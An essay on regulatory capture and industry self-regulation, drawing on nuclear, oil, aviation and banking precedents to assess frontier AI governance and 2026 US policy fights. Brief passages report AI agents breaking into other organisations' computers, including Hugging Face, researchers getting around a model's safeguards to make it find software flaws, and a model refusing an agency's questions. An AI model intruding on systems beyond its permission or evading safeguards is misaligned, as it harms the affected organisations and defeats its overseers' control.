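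The hardest early test for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors reported from 1984 that employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough. Then the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan to reopen it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure alone had failed for more than two years, but INPO knew enough about the plant to make the regulator's order effective.

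The Deepwater Horizon commission reported that the nuclear industry had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s and had cut radiation accident rates to a sixth. It credited part of this to INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body, but nobody can say how much, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and no comparable group of plants operated outside INPO. The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

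King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry's INPO involved fewer companies than the chemical industry's Responsible Care, that regulation limited competition between those companies, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish offenders. A utility that sold electricity in its own territory lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor. It also stood to lose an extremely valuable plant in an accident, whereas an AI developer whose agents break into someone else's computers still has its model.

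The methods of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would not satisfy everyone who distrusts AI companies. INPO keeps its grades for nuclear plants secret from the public, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

### The same oil companies in two places

Many of the same companies drilled offshore in both American and European waters, under different rules. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked from 2004 to 2009.

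Britain had long required each offshore oil operator to make a "safety case", a documented argument that it had identified the hazards of its installation and could control them. In the United States, officials adopted as regulations many standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, which also lobbied for it. Company representatives told the commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon blowout that the institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". The institute resisted a compulsory safety management system for years. The government announced one in September 2010, five months after the blowout.

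The figures cover deaths at work, not blowouts, and differences in working practices may explain some of the gap. They are still evidence against the idea that safety depends mainly on who runs a company, because the same chief executives were responsible for operations on both sides of the Atlantic.

### Aviation: a regulator that relied on the company

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees, who have expertise it lacks. The results looked excellent for a long time. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while flights grew at least tenfold. Delegation was only one of many possible reasons for the improvement.

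Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight control software called MCAS acted on faulty readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames Boeing for bad engineering assumptions and a lack of openness. It also blames the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight", which it attributes to regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The report replies that if an aircraft model could comply with the rules and still crash twice, the rules needed to be fixed.

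*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and procedures had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The inspector general also doubted that the FAA could reliably spot future dangers at the Boeing unit to which it delegates work.

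The employees in that unit answered to Boeing while working on the FAA's behalf. The FAA accused Boeing of putting undue pressure on them, in two cases that ended in a $1.21 million settlement, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The crashes killed 346 people. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) records that Boeing then agreed to pay over $2.5 billion in criminal penalties and compensation, which is about 2,000 times the FAA settlement.

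The 737 MAX is evidence against trusting a company to check itself, but it is equally strong evidence against a regulator that has legal power and too little knowledge to use it. Still, the FAA was able to ground the aircraft once the danger was obvious, and it did so for 20 months. Proposals for AI mostly avoid the worst feature of the Boeing arrangement, in which the company's own employees did the evaluating, because they would use outside evaluators. But these proposals could repeat the FAA's mistake if government licensed private inspectors and kept too few experts to notice when the inspectors were wrong.

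### Investment banks: supervision they could leave

From 2004 to 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran a voluntary programme to supervise the largest investment banks. Congress had not made any agency clearly responsible for these groups as a whole. The SEC relied heavily on the banks to assess their own risks, and Bear Stearns and others badly misjudged what a fall in house prices would do to their mortgage investments. Bear Stearns had to sell itself to a rival in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, then ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

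That same month, the SEC's inspector general reported that the agency's staff had noticed Bear Stearns's high debts and its concentration in mortgage securities but had not made the bank reduce either. Bear Stearns still met the programme's capital requirements when it collapsed. Unlike the FAA, which had not understood the danger at Boeing, the SEC saw many of the warning signs and failed to act on them.

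Banks under compulsory supervision, such as Washington Mutual, also failed in 2008, so the voluntary design cannot be the whole explanation. It probably made matters worse, because a supervisor has little power to make expensive demands of a bank that can withdraw from supervision. Evaluators who work inside AI companies by invitation are in the same position.

### Trust that a company can lose

The enforcement pyramid that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) combines cooperation with compulsion. Regulators start with persuasion. If that fails, they move up to a warning, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence. They move back down if the company reforms.

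Officials then base their trust in a company on how it behaves under the law, and need not decide in advance whether its chief executive is a good person. OpenAI and xAI could start under the same light supervision and end up under very different regimes. Peach Bottom roughly followed this pattern, with INPO using persuasion and the NRC using compulsion.

The scheme needs a lot of information. Suppose a developer saves 10 a year by skipping safety tests. Officials give it a warning the first time they catch it and fine it 50 each time after that. A selfish developer will skip the tests until it is warned, and then compare the saving of 10 with the expected fine.

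| Chance of getting caught each year | Average wait for the warning | Expected yearly fine after it | What the developer does then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 25 | Runs the tests |
| 10% | 10 years | 5 | Keeps skipping them |

If inspection is good, starting gently allows about two years of missed tests. If it is poor, the developer can miss tests for ten years without penalty and still has no reason to change. Officials also need to know why a company failed, because they should help a developer that does not know how to contain its agents, or order it to stop, but fine one that knows how and prefers not to pay for it.

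The pyramid works only if officials are willing to use every level. California's maximum fine is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year. At the other extreme, a government might hesitate to switch off a model that hundreds of millions of people use. The European Union's range of penalties comes closest to the pyramid Ayres and Braithwaite described.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

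Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which describes King's research, says effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation. They also tend to have impartial checks and a way to revise their rules. James Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), adds that INPO worked on nuclear safety "and nothing else" and had the personal attention of chief executives.

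| | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Yes | No | Yes, apart from foreign rivals |
| Visible failures | Mostly | Accidents yes; pollution only through compulsory reports | Sometimes |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Credible sanctions | Strong | Weak | Weak in the US, stronger in the EU |
| Little competition | Yes | No | No |

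Frontier AI has few enough companies to form a self-regulating club, since five chief executives can coordinate more easily than 26. But a club of American developers would not include the Chinese companies close behind them, and xAI, given its record, might be a reluctant member.

AI failures are not always noticed, even by the organisations they affect. Hugging Face noticed its break-in, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not notice theirs. Outsiders could measure pollution in the chemical industry because federal law required companies to report it, and King and Lenox doubted that a study like theirs would have been possible in most other industries. A duty to report AI incidents would therefore help self-regulation as well as government.

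The developers' reputations are less closely tied than those of the nuclear utilities. A serious AI disaster would probably turn the public against all AI developers, but until then a developer known for caution can win customers when a careless rival makes a mistake. It therefore has a good reason to be careful but little reason to help the rival improve.

Competition also makes it harder to copy INPO's inspections. Inspectors on loan from OpenAI would learn Google's most valuable secrets, and the official in charge of offshore drilling raised the same worry about creating a version of INPO for the oil industry. INPO's inspectors also had a fairly clear idea of what a well-run reactor looked like. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the Deepwater Horizon commission that his industry's technology and locations kept changing, and implied that it could not copy INPO in every respect.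 AI changes much faster than oil drilling, and there is no agreement yet on how to show that a frontier model is safe.

The largest gap is in sanctions. The threat of regulation helped persuade both the chemical and nuclear power industries to found safety organisations, but the chemical industry's organisation then put little pressure on its members. AI developers could set up their own version of INPO without waiting for Congress, if they took care over antitrust law, and the evidence on chemical accidents suggests that it might do some good. But if a developer ignored it, as Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO, no American agency would have a clear power to order that developer to stop.

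## What public choice economics says about deregulation

Public choice economics applies to deregulation as well as regulation, because politicians who repeal a rule, or decide never to pass one, hear from the same lobbyists and answer to the same distracted voters as politicians who write rules. Stigler's followers have usually concluded that government should regulate less, but several scholars have worked out how the theory applies to deregulation.

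### Five companies and 130 million households

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI companies $400 million a year and would be worth $40 a year to each of 130 million households. Each year, the public would gain $5.2 billion and the companies would lose $2 billion, for a net gain to the country of $3.2 billion.

Suppose also that a $50 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of defeating the rule by 20 percentage points. That increase would be worth 0.2 × $400 million, or $80 million, to a single company in the first year alone, so the company would gain from paying for the whole campaign even if the other four contributed nothing. A household whose letter to Congress had a one-in-a-million chance of saving the rule could expect to gain 0.004 cents from sending it. A campaign group that persuaded one household in a hundred to give a dollar would raise only $1.3 million.

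Conversely, a rule that kept out cheaper rivals might be worth $400 million a year to each company and cost each household $40.

| | Companies | Households | Whole country | What the companies lobby for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful safety rule | −$2 billion | +$5.2 billion | +$3.2 billion | Defeat or repeal |
| Rule that keeps out rivals | +$2 billion | −$5.2 billion | −$3.2 billion | Adoption, then no repeal |

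The companies' incentive to lobby is equally strong in both cases, and the households' incentive is equally weak. Heavy lobbying by an industry is therefore evidence of how much money it has at stake, but not of whether the rule is good.

Organised groups other than the AI companies might also press a central AI regulator for protection from competition. Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI threatens the interests of schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies, among others.

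### Deregulation that an industry buys

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses "corrosive capture" for cases in which companies get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed at the public's expense. Carpenter and Moss think most of the capture that has alarmed people in recent decades is corrosive. Companies can easily unite behind weaker rules, which save all of them money, whereas a barrier to entry helps some companies and hurts others.

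One example is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. The state laws stopped covering many lenders without being repealed.

Carpenter and Moss also complain that people allege capture far too readily. They would require three things of anyone who makes the charge:

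- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for critics to refute;
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- evidence that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Proving regulatory capture takes more than showing that an industry had a motive or that it gained. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one lawyer expected. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator that Stigler cited, the clearest American case, but they doubt that anyone has fully proved the industry's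 part even there.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which leaves a rule worth having, from strong capture, which does not. In the earlier example of good and bad leaders, capture that halved the rule's effect was strong, because the rule then cost more than the harm it prevented. Stigler's followers would abolish such a rule. Carpenter and Moss suggest that replacing it with a rule that works may be a better remedy for strong corrosive capture, since abolishing a rule the industry has already weakened would give the industry the rest of what it wanted.

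### Lobbying before the financial crisis

The most detailed evidence on whether companies can buy deregulation comes from American finance. In *Three's Company*, Igan and Mishra (2011) studied 47 bills on financial regulation from 1999 to 2006. Many were new versions of earlier bills, so the economists could see whether a legislator who had opposed deregulation in one version supported it in the next. They compared these switches with how much financial companies had spent lobbying on each bill. They also controlled for anything about a legislator that stayed the same within a two-year Congress, such as party or constituents' views.

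In a 2012 draft of the paper published as *Wall Street, Capitol Hill, and K Street* (2014), legislators were 37 percentage points more likely to switch towards deregulation when lobbying on a bill was one standard deviation higher. They were 2.5 points more likely to switch if one of the lobbyists had once worked for them or for a committee on which they sat. The association between each extra dollar of lobbying and switching was also about twice as strong when such a connection existed. The published version also reports a positive association.

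Legislators introduced bills against predatory lending 15 times in the House and twice in the Senate. Only one, in 2007, passed the House, and it died in a Senate committee. *Making Friends* (Igan and Mishra, 2011), a summary for general readers, reports that bills the industry disliked were far less likely to pass than bills that deregulated it.

Only 10 of the 47 bills in the study reached a recorded vote, so Igan and Mishra had to infer legislators' positions on the rest from the bills they sponsored. A legislator who ignored a bill to tighten the rules therefore counted as favouring deregulation. The study is good evidence that lobbying and deregulation went together before the crisis, but lobbyists may have spent most on bills that were already gaining support, so it is weaker evidence that lobbying caused deregulation.

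### Why bad rules last, and why some fall

Another group of public choice economists asked why governments rarely repeal rules that benefit a few people at everyone else's expense. Gordon Tullock used taxi permits to explain this in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975). Suppose a permit brings its owner an extra $10,000 a year. If investors expect a return of 5%, the permit sells for about $200,000. The first owner, who got it free, keeps that gain when he sells. The next owner earns only an ordinary living after paying for the permit, but would lose $200,000 if the city let anyone drive a taxi. Tullock concluded that governments should avoid creating such privileges.

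By the same reasoning, delaying regulation can create a trap. People who buy shares in AI companies at prices that assume light rules will lose money if strict rules arrive. If OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, many ordinary savers could have a stake in keeping the rules light.

Robert McCormick, William Shughart and Robert Tollison gave a second reason in *The Disinterest in Deregulation* (1984). Suppose the companies had spent as much on winning the rule that kept out rivals as it was worth to them. Economists call such spending rent-seeking. The rule then cost the country the equivalent of $5.2 billion a year, since lobbying used up the companies' gain of $2 billion. Repeal would save households $5.2 billion but take $2 billion from the companies, so the country would recover only $3.2 billion, because the work already put into lobbying cannot be recovered. Repeal may recover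 more if the companies have to keep lobbying every year to protect the rule, but preventing the rule would still save more than repealing it.

Congress nevertheless deregulated airlines and trucking. In 1978 it freed airlines to choose their routes and fares, although most of the large airlines and their unions had opposed the idea. In 1980 it removed most of the limits on entering the trucking business, over the objections of the established trucking companies and the Teamsters, the drivers' union. Permits that trucking companies had bought for large sums lost most of their value, which is the loss that Tullock thought would prevent repeal.

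Sam Peltzman reviewed these cases and others in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989) and argued that regulation had often let costs rise until little profit was left to defend. Airlines, for example, could not compete on price, so they competed by flying more often, with emptier planes. This explanation works fairly well for airlines, but Peltzman conceded that it does not work for trucking, where companies and drivers were still gaining a great deal from regulation when Congress deregulated the industry.

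The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk put more weight on ideas and ambition in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985). Economists of both parties agreed that the rules raised prices. Senator Edward Kennedy's 1975 hearings drew attention to much lower fares on flights within California and Texas, which federal officials did not control. With inflation high, cheaper tickets were a popular cause, and politicians could win credit by taking on the industry.

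These cases show that organised interests can lose when someone exposes a hidden cost, but they are a poor precedent for removing safety rules. Congress ended federal control of airline fares and routes but kept the Federal Aviation Administration's power to regulate aircraft safety, and a frontier AI law would mostly resemble that power.

### The campaign against state AI laws

AI companies and their investors have sought deregulation mainly by trying to limit what the states can do. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a result that a simple reading of Stigler would not predict. But state officials had a concentrated interest too, since the moratorium would have taken away some of their power, and governors and attorneys general from both parties opposed it. The margin also exaggerates the opposition, since Senator Ted Cruz, who had led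 the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

The campaign then moved to the White House. According to Broadband Breakfast, in December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". States kept passing AI laws anyway. CCIA, the trade group, counted 131 enacted in 2025, and in May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto another, but he signed it.

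By Carpenter and Moss's test, it is plausible but unproved that the executive order is an example of corrosive capture. The order tried to weaken state rules without putting a federal rule in their place, and it gave the industry's lobbyists much of what the Senate had refused them. But one national standard might serve the public better than fifty state ones, and Trump had his own reason to want lighter rules: competition with China. Carpenter and Moss add that deregulation fits their definition less well when voters endorse it in elections, and Trump's party had promised in 2024 to repeal his predecessor's order on AI.

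New York is a similar case. In late 2025 Leading the Future, a political network funded by AI investors, began advertising against Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* notes that shortly afterwards Governor Kathy Hochul was reported to be considering a weaker version of the act. The version she signed in December cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which clearly favours the industry. However, the changes also brought New York closer to California's law, and the advertisements attacked Bores, not Hochul, so the industry's influence on her decision is uncertain.

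### The companies' changes of position

Sam Altman has changed his public position on AI regulation several times. In May 2023, he asked for a licensing agency. Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that, according to the AI Now Institute, asked the largest developers for only basic documentation and review of a narrow class of models. In May 2025, he told senators he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, 2025). On July 29, 2026, eight days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, he said he supported legislation to slow AI development (Semafor, *Altman says he supports AI regulation*, 2026).

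A public choice economist would notice that each position suited OpenAI at the time. In 2023 the company was well ahead, and a licence might have cost its rivals more than it cost OpenAI. In 2025 it was raising money for enormous data centres under an administration that disliked regulation. By July 2026 its agents had caused a scandal, and opposing all rules would have looked terrible.

The kinder explanation is that Altman learned something from the July attack, which was real evidence of danger and came before his latest change. The attack also changed the politics, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Legislators can avoid having to choose between them by asking OpenAI which clauses of each bill it supports and comparing its answers with what its lobbyists request in private. This comparison matters because Wei, Ezell and colleagues report in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune”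 Policy?* that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

Anthropic changed its position as well. It first opposed SB 1047, then said the benefits of an amended version "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It has since supported several state laws and asked for much stricter federal ones. Anthropic also has something to gain from regulation. If one of the five companies in the invented example already did everything the rule required, the rule would cost it nothing and each of its rivals $400 million a year. That company would lobby for the rule whether or not it was good for the public.

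### Money on both sides

Both camps spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists its biggest donors as the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million. Public First wants stricter regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that its political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

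NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives the totals after the election:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Winners among the candidates it backed for Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Bores's primary for the US House | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

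Bores lost. Citation Needed puts Leading the Future's spending at $37.3 million, but it counts only money spent directly for or against candidates.

Leading the Future's success rate of 85% means little, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. It and an allied committee spent over $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina. It also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI regulation. Public First chose harder races, but it lost the Bores race despite spending nearly twice as much as its rival. Adam Kovacevich, head of a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) in June that it was too early to call any of these strategies a complete success or failure.

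Election results may be the wrong measure of a network's influence, because defeating one legislator can frighten many others, and the network never has to spend money against those who give in. Critics accuse Leading the Future of trying to intimidate legislators in this way. If so, the strategy partly backfired. Its campaign against Bores mobilised its opponents, and Brockman withdrew a further gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI staff. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis which found that, shortly before the election, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

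Supporters of regulation have been less suspicious of political spending on their own side. The campaign group Demand Progress tracks only Leading the Future's spending, partly because Anthropic seems "somewhat less evil", as Ryan Cooper puts it in The American Prospect. Demand Progress has limited resources, so this choice may be sensible if Anthropic's aims are better, but public choice economics gives no reason to trust a company's political spending because its cause is attractive.

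### Whether the industry has already captured AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and campaign groups. None then worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that worries about barriers to entry made no sense when a single training run cost a billion dollars.

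The experts therefore worried much more about corrosive capture than about the kind Stigler described. They mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews, and ordinary lobbying in 13. However, most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small, the researchers chose it partly for convenience, and the interviews took place before Trump returned to office, so they provide little evidence about policy now.

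In the second study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a more alarming conclusion. They counted 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles and urged policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. They first listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do. Two researchers then read each article separately and noted which mechanisms it described. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on some but not all for 44, and agreed on none for 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

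The choice of articles also affected the count. The researchers had collected 25 of them because they concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second.

The larger problem is that Birhane and colleagues counted companies' public complaints that a rule is unfair, even though some rules are. They also counted violations of existing law, which are serious but are not the same as changing the law. Carpenter and Moss would ask which policies moved away from the public interest, and whether companies caused the change. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list is useful to anyone investigating a particular decision, but their count of 249 does not measure how far the industry controls AI policy.

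### When companies disagree and voters pay attention

Olson and Stigler mostly described industries that agreed on what they wanted and voters who were not paying attention. In November 2026, however, AI companies were divided and voters were angry. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

The economist Gary Becker's 1983 model fits such a situation better. In it, interest groups compete, and policy depends on how much pressure each applies. The losers from a wasteful policy lose more in total than the winners gain, so if both sides are equally well organised, the losers have more reason to fight. In the invented example, the households have $5.2 billion at stake and the companies $2 billion. Public First's money and the voters' anger narrow the gap between the two sides, which should help useful rules.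 Anger can also help bad rules, since voters who dislike AI may support anything that hurts the companies.

When rich groups oppose each other, some of their spending probably cancels out, which leaves politicians freer to follow voters. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who won by campaigning against data centres and technology billionaires. Politicians can now gain from opposing the technology industry, as Kennedy gained from opposing another industry in the 1970s.

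But few voters will learn how a statute defines a "critical safety incident", though they can see a data centre and read their electricity bills. If Peltzman's 1976 model of a politician balancing an industry against its customers applies here, politicians will favour voters more on conspicuous questions and companies more on technical ones. The public is probably weakest where the companies agree. For example, Leading the Future and Public First both promote AI, so neither is likely to pay for a campaign to ban superintelligence.

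The Senate's 60-vote threshold makes it hard to pass either a strict federal law or a bill to override state laws. The override would not need 60 votes if its supporters could attach it to a budget bill, as they tried to do in 2025. For now, most likely neither will pass.

### The same questions for a rule and a repeal

Public choice theory gives legislators reason to ask who gains from each proposal, who loses, and which of them helped write it. For Leading the Future's national framework, legislators can ask which state duties would disappear and whether anything would replace them. For Anthropic's proposals, they can ask which rivals the thresholds would cover and how those rivals' compliance costs would compare with Anthropic's. The theory gives no reason to presume that a new rule would be better or worse than no rule.

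Legislators cannot do this without the companies' help. In Chalfant (2026), *Debatable*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security says that officials often do not know which questions to ask. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, wants officials to collect as much information from companies as they can without letting the companies write the rules. Officials could address both concerns by publishing what each company asked for and having experts not paid by any AI company check the technical claims.

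Legislators must also decide whether a rule should expire if a later Congress does nothing. If the useful safety rule in the example were permanent, the five companies would need both houses and usually the president to repeal it. If it expired after five years, they would only need to block its renewal in one house. An expiry date on the rule that kept out rivals would instead help the public. A reasonable compromise for AI might be to make reporting duties permanent, since they cost little and are hard to use against competitors, and to let the power to block models expire unless Congress renews it. Congress would then have several years of reports to consult when deciding whether to renew that power.

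## Whether governments can be trusted with the power

Congress has not passed a law that lets the government block dangerous AI models, but in 2026 the Trump administration restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It stretched an old law in one case and asked the company in the other. How officials behaved in these and similar cases is the best available evidence of how they would use a stronger power. The test for officials is the same as for the companies' leaders, namely whether they were honest and competent, and what they stood to gain.

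### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a supplier too dangerous for military systems, or he might declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

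In August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California held these actions illegal (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Hegseth had relied on a 2010 law about sabotage by an "adversary". Before using it, a secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no milder measure would work, and explain the decision to Congress. Hegseth announced his decision three days before the date on the four-page memo justifying it. The record did not show that officials had considered any milder measure. The law also gave him no power over contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

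The judge doubted that officials believed their own warnings. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo, called Anthropic an unacceptable risk on March 2. Two days later he emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here." By the time of the hearing, the department accepted that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models. Its remaining complaint was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. The department was free to buy AI elsewhere for that reason, but the judge held that punishing the company for its criticism violated the First Amendment.

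The department had also used a 2018 law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under that law in September. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California decision but held that the 2018 law covers "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" and requires no bad motive.

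According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California judge had discounted what seems to be the same incident because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

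Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but the 2018 law does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

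This was mainly a case of too much power. Hegseth skipped the safeguards in one law and prevailed under another with weaker ones. The case also raises a question about Michael's honesty, because his memo and his email are hard to reconcile. Both are in the court record, which makes them stronger evidence than most of what is known about Altman.

### The restrictions of summer 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company that it needed an export licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger.

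The department had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Anthropic repeated the work, every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the only attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and the department lifted the controls on June 30.

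Anthropic is not a neutral witness. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If officials did fear this, acting within days was reasonable. But the department had not published its letter, so outsiders could not tell which danger it was responding to.

The legal basis was shaky. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had told companies in three opinions since 2009 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill to give the department this power was pending in Congress, which suggests the department lacked it. The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such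 as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

Next, in late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI submitted the names of customers, and officials approved about 20 companies. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the "long-term default". After more testing, it released the model widely on July 9.

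A source told Axios that the government had given permission, but a White House official replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was up to the companies. The official was right about the law, since Trump's June order rules out compulsory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

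There was too little law in both cases. Officials had a plausible worry about hacking and no proper procedure for dealing with it, so they improvised. There is little sign that they favoured either company, since OpenAI got similar treatment within two weeks. But letting officials approve customers by name would make favouritism easy.

### Utah and Nvidia

Doug Fiefia's HB 286, the Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports, would also have required large developers to publish plans to protect children who use chatbots. A state House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12 the White House sent the leader of the state senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda.

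No one gave a fuller public explanation. KUER (2026) reported that the bill's Republican sponsor in the state senate said the White House had national security concerns but did not explain them when asked. Trump's order against state AI laws, issued two months earlier, had made an exception for child safety. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the House then set the bill aside without a final vote, although Broadband Breakfast later wrote that it died in the state senate.

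The memo is not an abuse of legal power, because a president may lobby a state legislature and Utah's legislators were free to ignore him. But it suggests favouritism towards the industry as a whole, since the administration killed a fairly mild disclosure bill without saying what was wrong with it. Fiefia's defiance did not seem to bother Utah Republicans, who in June chose him over a sitting state senator in their primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

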